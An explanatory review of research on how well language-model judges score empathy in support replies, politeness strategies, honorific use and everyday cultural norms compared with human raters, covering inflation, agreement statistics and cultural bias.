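Badawi and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025 and presented the work in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their collection of ratings, MentalAlign-70k, covers 1,000 requests for support, each with one reply from the original source, usually a counsellor, and nine from chatbots. The clinical raters did not know who wrote the replies, and four language-model judges used the same rubric. For each judge, the analysis leaves out the replies from one chatbot, either the judge itself or a related model, because GPT-4o and other judges may favour them.

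The next table shows the empathy results on the 1-to-5 scale. It includes both forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC), but only the absolute-agreement form penalises one rater for scoring consistently higher or lower than another. The figures come from the paper's tables, which sometimes differ from its text.

| Judge | Human average | Judge's average | Inflation | Consistency ICC, with 95% interval | Absolute-agreement ICC |
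|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.99 | 4.57 | +0.58 | 0.88 (0.48 to 0.95) | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.05 | 4.69 | +0.64 | 0.91 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.99 | 4.70 | +0.70 | 0.84 (0.40 to 0.92) | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 3.96 | 4.78 | +0.82 | 0.84 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.29 |

All four judges inflated empathy scores by more than half a point, which matters for anyone who sets a minimum score. The clinical raters gave only one of the nine chatbots, GPT-4o, an average above 4.5 for empathy, but every judge's average over all the sources it rated was above 4.5.

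The judges inflated scores for some qualities more than others. On informativeness, Claude and o4-mini scored slightly below the human raters, and the largest inflation was 0.46, by GPT-4o. Every judge inflated empathy the most of the seven qualities, except Gemini, which inflated helpfulness a little more. A general tendency to score high therefore can't fully explain the result, and something about how these models assess emotional support probably contributes.

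The size of the inflation also depends on how far the human average is from the top of the scale. Human raters gave empathy about 4 out of 5 on average, so a judge could add at most about one point, and the judges added 58% to 78% of the possible increase. For safety, the human average was about 4.7. GPT-4o inflated safety by only 0.22, but that was about three-quarters of the possible increase.

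### Why the ordering is uncertain

The consistency ICCs are high, at 0.84 to 0.91, but the intervals around them run from poor to excellent. Badawi and colleagues bootstrapped the intervals by repeatedly drawing nine sources at random from the nine available, with repeats allowed, and computing the ICC each time. With so few sources, a single unusual one can largely determine the ICC.

The paper doesn't list the original reply's empathy average, but the other averages imply that the clinical raters gave it about 2.8. The chatbots' averages ranged from 3.6 to 4.6. Among the sources that GPT-4o rated, the original reply alone accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the human averages. A judge could therefore get much of its high ICC by recognising that chatbots sound more empathetic than the original replies. About 35% of random draws omit the original reply, which probably explains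 why the intervals' lower bounds are so low.

The judges agreed with the clinical raters that the original replies were less empathetic than the chatbots'. It is much less certain how well the judges can rank chatbots against one another, which is what developers usually need them to do.

### The two comparisons on one scale

Kumar's kappas describe agreement on single conversations, while Badawi's ICCs describe agreement on averages over 1,000 replies. Badawi and colleagues also print the average squared error on single replies, which makes it possible to calculate the weighted kappa that Kumar used. If the judge's scores were shuffled among the replies, the average squared gap would be the variance of the human scores, plus the variance of the judge's scores, plus the squared inflation. In symbols, with s for standard deviation and b for inflation:

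κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (s²human + s²judge + b²)

For GPT-4o, the average squared error was 1.39, the standard deviations were 0.98 and 0.60, and the inflation was 0.82. The denominator is about 1.98, so kappa is about 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.37 for Claude and 0.39 for o4-mini.

These values are close to the 0.35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached on the overall empathy question in Kumar's comparison, so the two projects had similar results when a judge gave a single empathy score to a single reply. Kumar's headline figure of 0.60 is higher mainly because it summarises 21 questions, most of them narrower. The sample scores in Kumar's prompt may also have helped, since Badawi's judges were given only written descriptions of each level.

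Inflation causes only part of the disagreement on single replies. Subtracting each judge's average inflation from its scores would raise kappa to between 0.44 and 0.48. The correlation between judges and clinical raters, which a constant inflation doesn't affect, was about 0.5 for every judge. So the judges also differ from the raters about which replies are more empathetic, and subtracting a constant can't fix that. Badawi and colleagues don't report how well their three raters agreed with one another, so it's unclear how much of the difference is the judges' error and how much is ordinary human disagreement.

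The two studies also rated different kinds of replies. People wrote all the replies in Kumar's comparison. For three of the four collections, Kumar and colleagues deliberately included ten conversations that crowdworkers had rated in the top quarter and ten from the bottom quarter. This variety makes high agreement easier to reach. Badawi's chatbots all had instructions to be supportive and emotionally attuned, and their replies often resemble each other. In the one conversation that the paper prints with every rating, four of the nine chatbots' replies begin with "It sounds like". Kumar's judges also inflated scores, but apparently less, since their ratings typically fell between the experts' and the crowdworkers'.

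*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how human raters and a group of judges rated the style of 300 model outputs. On single outputs, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the correlation substantially, to 0.78 for guardedness.

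### Were judges really unreliable on safety?

Badawi and colleagues concluded that judges were unreliable on safety and relevance. On safety, the consistency ICC was between 0.26 and 0.48 for three judges and 0.69 for Claude. The paper's text gives absolute agreement on the two qualities as 0.12 to 0.28, but that range omits Claude, which reached 0.60 on safety and 0.74 on relevance. Human scores for both qualities bunched near the top of the scale, and this narrow range may explain much of the low agreement.

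The paper's variance tables allow a rough test of this explanation. With two raters, the consistency ICC equals V / (V + E), where V is the true variance between sources and E is the disagreement left over after adjusting for each rater's average score. For GPT-4o on safety, V is about 0.015 and E is 0.016, which gives an ICC of 0.48. On guidance, V is about 0.31 and E is 0.056, which gives 0.85. The leftover disagreement was smaller on safety. If the sources had differed as much on safety as on guidance, with the same leftover disagreement, GPT-4o's ICC on safety would have been about 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.95 or higher for the other judges on safety, and 0.90 or higher for all four on relevance.

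Those figures are too optimistic, because E would probably grow if the sample contained more unsafe replies. For single replies, which give a more realistic picture, the correlation between judges and clinical raters is 0.36 to 0.52 for safety, 0.33 to 0.44 for relevance and 0.53 to 0.61 for guidance. Judges seem somewhat worse at safety and relevance, but the gap is far smaller than the ICCs suggest. Bunching explains most of the low reliability. These results don't show that judges lack the clinical knowledge to assess safety, which is the explanation Badawi and colleagues propose.

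Judges agreed more closely with people in a test that used specific safety criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Agreement between the judges' majority vote and the human consensus varied by criterion, from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". This resembles Kumar's contrast between visible behaviour and interpretation, since a missing referral is easier to spot than a reply that subtly builds on a delusion.

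### Japanese patients and simulated counselling

Average inflation can also hide errors in opposite directions. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese collection of short dialogues about living with chronic illness. Four models wrote dialogues for 100 situations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and three crowdworkers rated each dialogue from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for general empathy.

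| Model that wrote the dialogues | Judge | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| LLM-jp 13B, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 |
| Swallow 8B, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 |

The judge scored the strongest model almost a point higher than the crowdworkers did, and the two small Japanese models about 0.8 and 0.9 lower. Averaged over all four models, its scores were only about 0.1 below the crowdworkers', so the overall bias hides these errors. The small models' low scores may be partly due to a rule that automatically gave the lowest score to any dialogue in the wrong format, a mistake that small models make more often.

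The top of the scale is the bigger problem when comparing good chatbots. Gemini gave all 100 of o3-pro's dialogues a 5 for empathy, so its scores could not distinguish the better dialogues from the worse. Its scores for the other three models' dialogues correlated with the crowdworkers' scores at 0.46 to 0.72. Crowdworkers rated o3-pro and DeepSeek practically equal on empathy and rated DeepSeek slightly higher on harmlessness and on making the patient feel secure, but Gemini rated o3-pro higher on all three.

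She and colleagues read the dialogues on which the ratings differed most. In some, o3-pro had pointed out the patient's mistake and suggested that there was still time to correct it. The crowdworkers wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's frustration first, and they felt that constructive advice added pressure. When asked to explain its scores, Gemini emphasised politeness, accurate information and suitable advice. This explanation is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern of ratings. She and colleagues also recommend choosing a judge that is more capable than the model it rates, but they tested only one judge, so their results can't establish that rule.

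Human disagreement limits what any such comparison can show. For *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated counselling dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a client's own reasons for change. Two raters with backgrounds in clinical psychology scored 120 of the dialogues on six qualities, including empathy, using the same rubric as the judge. Agreement between the two raters (weighted kappa) was 0.51 overall and highest, at 0.79, for adherence to the method, which has countable signs such as the number of reflections per question.

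### Newer judges

The judges in Kumar's and Badawi's comparisons are now at least a year old. Two tests from 2026 used newer judges on related tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six people and Claude Opus 4.6 whether chatbot replies contained specific violations defined in a rubric. Kappa between Claude and the people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 among the people themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.72 with the same people. These figures don't show that newer models have improved at scoring empathy, because Gemini 2.5 Pro already did well on this kind of yes-or-no question in Kumar's comparison.

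*MindTailor* (2026) is closer to the question because it concerns emotional support. Three judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared replies from a new support system with those from three alternatives. Experts had rated the same replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings into wins, losses and ties in two ways. The judges' verdicts matched the experts' in 49% to 69% of cases. When the researchers left out ties, the verdicts matched in 58% to 77% of cases. Guessing would give 50%. The judges agreed with each other in more than 80% of cases without ties.

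The judges may therefore share preferences that the experts lack. The method could also explain part of the gap, since the judges chose between replies directly while the experts' choices came from separate ratings. Neither test measures whether newer judges still score empathy too high, because the tests used yes-or-no labels and choices between two replies rather than five-point scores.

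## Can judges recognise politeness?

Judges recognise politeness well when it is explicit in the wording, as with "please" and "thank you". They do worse when it depends on a hint, a relationship or what the speaker privately thinks. In most of the tests, judges name the kind of politeness in a message rather than score how polite it is, so the evidence is less direct than it is for empathy.

### Four ways to ask for lecture notes

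Brown and Levinson's theory of face describes four ways to say something that might impose or offend. Below, a student uses each one to ask Maya, a classmate, for her notes.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | Says it directly | "Lend me your notes from Tuesday." |
| Positive politeness | Shows liking or common ground | "You take the best notes, Maya. Help a friend out and lend me Tuesday's?" |
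| Negative politeness | Plays down the imposition | "Sorry to ask, but would you mind lending me Tuesday's notes for an hour?" |
| Off-record | Hints | "I missed Tuesday's lecture, and the exam is on Friday." |

The off-record version contains no request. Maya has to work out that the student wants something, and the student can deny it if Maya is annoyed.

None of the four strategies is always polite. In the theory, the right one depends on the power difference between the two people, how well they know each other and how big the favour is. Bluntness may be fine between close friends. A judge can therefore name the strategy correctly and still misjudge whether the message was polite.

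### A test on werewolves and piano recitals

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, studied whether polite wording changed how language models treated one another in Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out who among them is a werewolf. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge to label the strategy behind each remark. The judge saw the remark, the speaker and the stage of the game, briefly described the remark's purpose, and then chose a strategy. They ran it three times on each remark and kept the majority label.

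To check the judge, the researchers took 13 remarks from the games and had another model rewrite each one in all four strategies. Two of them labelled the resulting 52 items without seeing the intended strategy. They agreed on 43, and the judge gave the same label on 39 of those, for a kappa of 0.88. (This kappa is unweighted, which means it treats all wrong labels alike, because the strategies have no order.) On all 52 items, including the less clear ones on which the two researchers disagreed, the judge's kappa was 0.74 with one researcher and 0.77 with the other, about the same as the 0.77 between the researchers. That is a good result, but the items were easy because a model had written them to fit textbook definitions.

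The judge did worse on 135 items from Zhao and Hawkins, in which one person comments on another's performance, such as a recital or a presentation. Its accuracy was 70% and its kappa was 0.59.

| Published label | Items | Judge gave the same label | Judge said "bald on-record" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Positive politeness | 45 | 32 | 11 |
| Negative politeness | 45 | 31 | 10 |
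| Off-record | 14 | 1 | 11 |

The judge labelled all 31 bald remarks correctly, partly because it overused the label. It applied it to 63 remarks in total. It identified only one of the 14 off-record remarks.

Li and colleagues attribute the off-record result to the judge having less information than the people who made the published labels. Those people knew the speaker's true opinion, given as a private rating from 0 to 3. If someone who rated a recital 0 says "It was interesting", the remark is an understatement and counts as off-record criticism. The judge saw only the remark, which could just as well be mild praise.

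This explanation is convincing for those 14 remarks, but they account for only 13 of the judge's 40 errors. Another 21 came from labelling positive or negative politeness as bald, and a hidden opinion doesn't obviously explain those. The prompt's warning not to choose a label from politeness markers alone may have contributed. Calling the published labels "human labels" also overstates their certainty. Zhao and Hawkins had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft them, then checked and corrected them by hand, and note that other researchers might label many cases differently.

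Hints were also difficult in the Werewolf rewrites, where nobody had a private rating to consult. The judge recognised six of the nine hints that both researchers had labelled off-record. Both researchers thought only one of the rewriter's 13 off-record versions kept the original meaning, because accusations softened into hints often stopped being accusations.

These errors affect how the judge's labels can be used. In 30 ordinary games, the judge labelled 88% of the remarks it classified bald and 3% off-record. Li and colleagues treat the off-record figure as a minimum. The 88% may be too high for the same reason, and because the judge sometimes mistook softened remarks for bald ones.

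### When the words are not enough

If one person loved a recital and another hated it, but both say "It was interesting", a judge that sees only the words has to give both remarks the same label. Even a better model would need more information to tell them apart.

The information a judge needs depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If someone comments on a pianist's recital, identifying the speaker's strategy may require knowing their private opinion of it. But the pianist doesn't know that opinion, so predicting how polite the remark seemed requires knowing what the pianist knows about who the speaker is, how they usually talk and perhaps how the recital went. Researchers can often put some of this in the prompt.

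Mock politeness, which is polite in form but hostile in intent, shows how much such background matters. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes its test from the Chinese historical drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival on being "truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days". Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that the child may not be his.

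The models received each line with its scene and cast, and had to classify it as genuine politeness, mock politeness or open rudeness. GPT-4o was right 63.2% of the time and GPT-5 59.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The much newer GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash both reached 89.6%. Results from 2024 or 2025 judges may therefore badly understate how well current models can recognise mock politeness, at least when they have this context.

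Predicting how each listener would react remained harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4% when it described the reactions in its own words, and 79.6% when it chose a listener's private conclusion from four options. Part of that gap arises because writing an answer is harder than choosing one.

The test has two weaknesses as a measure of social understanding. Its correct answers are based mainly on one commentator's reading of the drama, and the drama is famous, so models may have been trained on discussions of it. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names in 508 items, Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, which suggests that the model relied partly on information about the characters from its training.

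Explaining mock politeness in the prompt does not reliably help models recognise it. Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, tested six models on 100 Chinese exchanges and concluded that definitions generally helped, but accuracy rose for only three of the six. The models scored between 72% and 86% without definitions or examples, and between 83% and 88% with both. Kang and colleagues found that adding a textbook definition lowered the accuracy of all three models they tried, by 4.6 to 15.8 percentage points. These results are a reason to test any rubric that includes linguistic theory against human labels before using it.

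### "Please", hedges and "we"

Computer programs have long relied on visible markers to detect politeness. The Stanford Politeness Corpus, a 2013 collection of online requests with human politeness ratings, led to programs that predicted the ratings from features such as hedges and deferential phrases. Language models can use much more information than these markers, but some of their mistakes still look like the result of counting them.

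In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the politeness of short conversation snippets from 1 to 5 and explain each rating. A judge, GPT-5-mini, split the explanations into separate claims and graded how well each claim matched criteria that psychologists had approved. Experts then reviewed some of the judge's grades. They agreed with it about explicit courtesies, such as a claim that saying "thank you" showed appreciation. But they found that it often gave too much credit to claims about "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which don't always signal politeness. It also gave full credit to a claim that "we" expressed solidarity, although the "we" referred to an institution and wasn't a sign of friendliness.

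This evidence is indirect, because GPT-5-mini was grading explanations of politeness rather than the politeness of the messages. The review also identifies the kind of error the judge made without measuring how often it occurred. Not all judges err in this direction. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its warning about markers, classified as bald ten remarks whose published label was negative politeness, the category that includes hedging.

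*T-FIX* also measures the error in the models' own politeness ratings, which is a more direct test. Across six models and four prompt styles, the average squared error on 100 snippets was between 0.67 and 1.06, or a typical error of 0.8 to 1 point on the five-point scale. This error is at least as large as the average gain from polite rewriting in Pei and Jurgens's workplace emails. The snippets were a different kind of text from the emails, but an error of that size could easily hide a real improvement in a single message.

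### How models are polite themselves

Models also use politeness differently from people. Zhao and Hawkins gave 156 people and three models from 2024 the same scenarios, in which someone asks for an opinion on a performance. The scenarios specified how much the speaker had liked it and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. The more the speaker had liked the performance, the more positive politeness and the less negative politeness people used. The models also became warmer, but they kept hedging even when they had only praise to give. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will take hedged praise for faint praise.

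Evaluators preferred the models' replies to the human ones in 66% of trials. The mix of strategies barely differed between the replies they preferred and the ones they rejected, so even a perfect count of strategies would be little help in predicting which reply people prefer. The evaluators were also outsiders reading a scenario, and they may have picked whichever reply sounded nicer without checking whether it matched the speaker's opinion.

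Zhao and Hawkins's study shows the risk of relying on a judge to count strategies without manual correction. They measured differences between mixes of strategies on a scale where 0 means identical. The human and model replies differed by 0.023, while GPT-4.1's draft labels differed from the corrected labels by 0.073 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 0.026. Left uncorrected, the labelling errors could have been larger than the difference the study set out to find.

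### Korean and Japanese honorifics

Some languages mark respect through grammar. A Korean speaker chooses a speech level, mostly through the verb ending, and the wrong level can sound rude or oddly stiff. In *LoCar*, a project by the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a car assistant's reply kept to the required level. The table shows how often, on average, eight judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators.

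| Speech level | Typical use | Judges alone | Judges plus a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hae* | Close friends and family | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *Haeyo* | Everyday polite speech | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| *Hapsyo* | Formal speech, as with strangers | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The judges often confused the two polite levels. GPT-5-mini agreed with people on only 48% of the *hapsyo* replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 81%. Three other judges scored 39%, the same as a judge that approved every reply would have scored, since people had accepted 21 of the 54 *hapsyo* replies.

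Under the rule, a program checks the ending of each sentence and fails the reply if any ending belongs to another speech level. This raised overall agreement from 0.69 to 0.94. The higher figure may be somewhat optimistic, because Jeong and colleagues added the rule after seeing the judges' mistakes on the same set of replies. Still, a rule is clearly better than a language model's judgement when grammar determines the answer.

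But the test measures only whether a reply keeps to an assigned level, not whether that level suits the relationship, which is what makes an honorific polite. Checking endings can't settle this, because an ending that is right for a client can be absurd when used with a brother.

There is even less evidence for Japanese, and there seems to be no published test of judges on Japanese honorifics specifically. These honorifics, called *keigo*, express respect for superiors and outsiders and humility about oneself. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) notes that using them incorrectly can come across as rude. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model must pick the right verb form for a given relationship, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. That tests how a model would speak, but a model that chooses well might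 still judge other people's choices badly.

The closest substitute is a comparison of how judges and people rate Japanese emails. For *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) collected requests and refusals written by learners, along with versions rewritten by native speakers. Native raters scored the learners 0.49 points lower than the native speakers on a five-point scale of how approachable, trustworthy and considerate they seemed. All six judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also scored the learners lower, but by at most 0.38 points. Orita and colleagues suggest that judges respond more to the text, while people respond more to the kind of person they imagine wrote it.

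Some of the human penalty may be prejudice against foreigners, so the judges' milder reaction isn't necessarily a fault. But a learner who asks a judge whether an email sounds considerate may get a more reassuring answer than a Japanese reader would give. The study can't show how much honorifics contributed, because the learners' emails also differed in grammar and vocabulary.

### Rudeness between friends

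Friends often insult each other affectionately, and a judge that takes the words literally will mark this as rude. There seems to be no direct test of how often judges make this mistake, and neither of the Chinese tests of mock politeness has a category for friendly rudeness.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows why the missing category matters. Someone arrives late at a barbecue restaurant and apologises, and a companion replies that such a busy man has done the place a great honour by coming. The dataset labels this as mock politeness, a type of impoliteness. The reply would be impolite between strangers, but between old friends it could be ordinary teasing. A judge that agreed with the label would count as correct in this test even if the latecomer had taken the reply as a friendly joke.

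## How well do judges know what is appropriate, and in which cultures?

The leading models of 2025 predicted Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour more closely than almost any individual American's own ratings matched them. Across 90 societies, models estimated the differences at about half their measured size and often misjudged which societies were stricter. Both findings concern estimates of norms, but judges also have to score actual replies. Their scores agreed with people's fairly consistently when the prompt spelled out the relevant norm, but erratically when it didn't.

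### Predicting the American average

Strimling and colleagues compared models with 555 Americans recruited online for an earlier study in January 2023. Each participant rated 50 of the 555 scenarios, so each scenario received about 40 ratings. In May 2025, GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating of each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. Its estimates differed from the human average by 0.68 points on a scale from 0 to 9, and no participant's ratings were that close. Three other models came near this result in August.

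| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with whole-number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could answer only in whole numbers. GPT-5's estimates matched which behaviours people rated as more or less appropriate slightly better than GPT-4.5's, explaining 91% of the variation in human averages against 89%, but its average error was larger.

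However, the models predicted an average, while each participant gave a personal rating. Suppose half the raters give a behaviour a 9 and the other half give it a 5. The average is 7, so every participant misses it by 2 points, including those who know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 7 makes no error. Strimling and colleagues argue that people giving such ratings mainly report a shared norm, which would make the comparison fairer. Their argument is more convincing for fighting in church than for chewing gum on a date, where people may have different tastes.

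A follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), addresses most of this objection. It asked 320 people to estimate the average and compared them with six models. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, though this is a weaker result than outperforming all 555 participants. People often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though they were estimating a population's average, which is rarely at either end of the scale.

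### Errors that models share

A model with a small average error can still make very large errors on some scenarios. The table shows four scenarios on which several models were far from the human average.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
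| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture when they rated reading in church, while three of the models treated it as reading privately and ignoring the service. GPT-5 made the opposite error and rated it too high. Mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk at the movies, although it usually sounds like a fault. Films and novels often show couples kissing in cinemas but include little about the people sitting behind them. These explanations are guesses, since nobody examined how the models arrived at their ratings.

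The models tended to err in the same direction. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the four models' errors were equal in size and unrelated, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error. With the correlations that Strimling and colleagues report, it would reduce the error by only about a fifth.

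The follow-up found the same pattern. Combining several models' estimates improved accuracy only a little, while combining people's estimates improved it a lot, because people made different errors. Groups that mixed people and models were the most accurate. Agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a norm, and a panel of them will correct fewer errors than its size suggests.

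### Ninety societies

All these results are for the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, by Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, extends the test to 90 societies. The human ratings come from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, by Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in which 25,422 people rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Four models then estimated each society's average rating of each behaviour in each situation.

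Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested whether a model gets the size of cultural differences right and whether it can tell which societies are more permissive. To measure the size of the differences, they divided the standard deviation of the model's 90 estimates for each scenario by the standard deviation of the 90 survey averages. A ratio of 1 means the model's societies differ as much as the real ones, and a lower ratio indicates cultural compression, in which the model makes societies look more alike than they are. To test whether the model can tell which societies are more permissive, they correlated its estimates with the survey averages across societies.

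| Model | Spread between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Every model estimated the differences at less than half the size measured in the survey. Some of the survey's variation is chance, since the typical average comes from only 54 ratings. Allowing for that raises the ratios of estimated to measured differences slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40. The researchers had registered a prediction that models would underestimate the differences before they tested the three newer models.

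The survey may not represent each society well, because its respondents were volunteers and 70% of them were students. A model could be right about Brazilians in general and still miss the views of Brazilian students. But in the 54 societies with enough students to check, the students' averages were almost identical to the full sample's. Telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers raised its correlation across societies only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey also matched nationally representative surveys reasonably well on questions about values, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Representative data on everyday norms would still be a better test.

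### How both results can be true

The last column of the table shows how a model can predict norms well without capturing much of how they vary between societies. Within a single society, the models' estimates followed the survey closely across the 150 scenarios, separating acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones. Most of these distinctions hold nearly everywhere, so a model can get them right with little information specific to that society.

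An invented example with three societies and two behaviours makes this concrete.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating in a park, survey | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Eating in a park, model | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Shouting in a library, survey | −1.0 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Shouting in a library, model | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

Over all six pairs of numbers, the correlation between survey and model is 0.96, which is high because the model separates eating from shouting, where most of the variation lies. But for each behaviour, the model's estimates differ between societies by only 0.6 points, half the 1.2-point range of the survey averages. The model also rates B as the most permissive society, when the survey shows it is A, and the model's correlation with the survey across societies is 0.5. Its average error is 0.4 points, the same as that of a model that ignored the society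 and always answered 1.4 for eating and −1.6 for shouting.

A test in one country can't reveal that the four models shrank the differences between societies. Within societies, they exaggerated the differences between behaviours. Their ratings there were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey's, so the compression between societies doesn't come from a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers.

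The models' lead over individual people was also less general than the American results suggested. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's average ratings than 82% of that society's respondents did. The figure was 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% for GPT-5 and 46% for GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, it ranged from 2% to 17% in the society where the model did worst, and from 92% to 99% in the society where it did best.

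### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

Models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing. It was 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of the behaviours was nearly the same for the other models.

Survey respondents also said why someone might disapprove of each behaviour, and the models did best on behaviours for which respondents often cited vulgarity. This held after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity, which would give models more to learn from. Travel writers may well warn visitors about kissing in public, but they are less likely to describe how people feel about talking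 in a waiting room. The survey covered only 15 behaviours, so this explanation is provisional.

The exception is only somewhat reassuring for someone who wants a model to judge polite or supportive conversation. Arguing and using a mobile phone are closer to what such a judge would assess, and GPT-5's correlations for these were only 0.16 and 0.12.

### Asking in the local language

The main test used English prompts, which may have understated the models' knowledge. To check, the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original questionnaires. The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates spread out, recovering 22% to 69% of the missing variation.

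Estimates that vary more aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers also asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a society's own language moved the estimates somewhat closer to the real differences, but by no more than about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. It didn't help the other two models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between them, whether asked in English or Arabic.

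PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a study of moral values with similar results. The models underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, even when the researchers used local languages.

The models also had difficulty estimating how norms changed over time. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered many of the same scenarios in 26 societies, and the models estimated ratings for both periods. They got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios, whereas always guessing that norms had loosened would have been right for 56%.

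### When the prompt names no society

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling also used a prompt that, like many judge prompts, did not name a society. Three of the four models then gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to those it had given for Australia, with the United States a close second.

These default ratings were a poorer match for Americans' own survey answers. In a ranking of all 90 societies by how closely their surveyed norms matched a model's default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default ratings reflected a picture of American norms that differs from what Americans said in the survey.

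In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found a similar default in three smaller models that gave advice on everyday situations in 75 countries. When the prompt didn't name a country, the advice fitted the documented norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The models' internal state just before they answered changed least when the country named was the United States, which suggests that it was already their default.

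*Jury Duty* (2026) observes that a judge's cultural assumptions are unstated and aren't visible in the resulting metric, so an evaluation can appear neutral when it isn't.

### Do models know less about poorer countries?

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested models on etiquette from 75 countries and found that they adapted better to English-speaking cultures than to those of the Global South. Newer results look similar at first. After removing each society's overall difference in level, the models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the Human Development Index.

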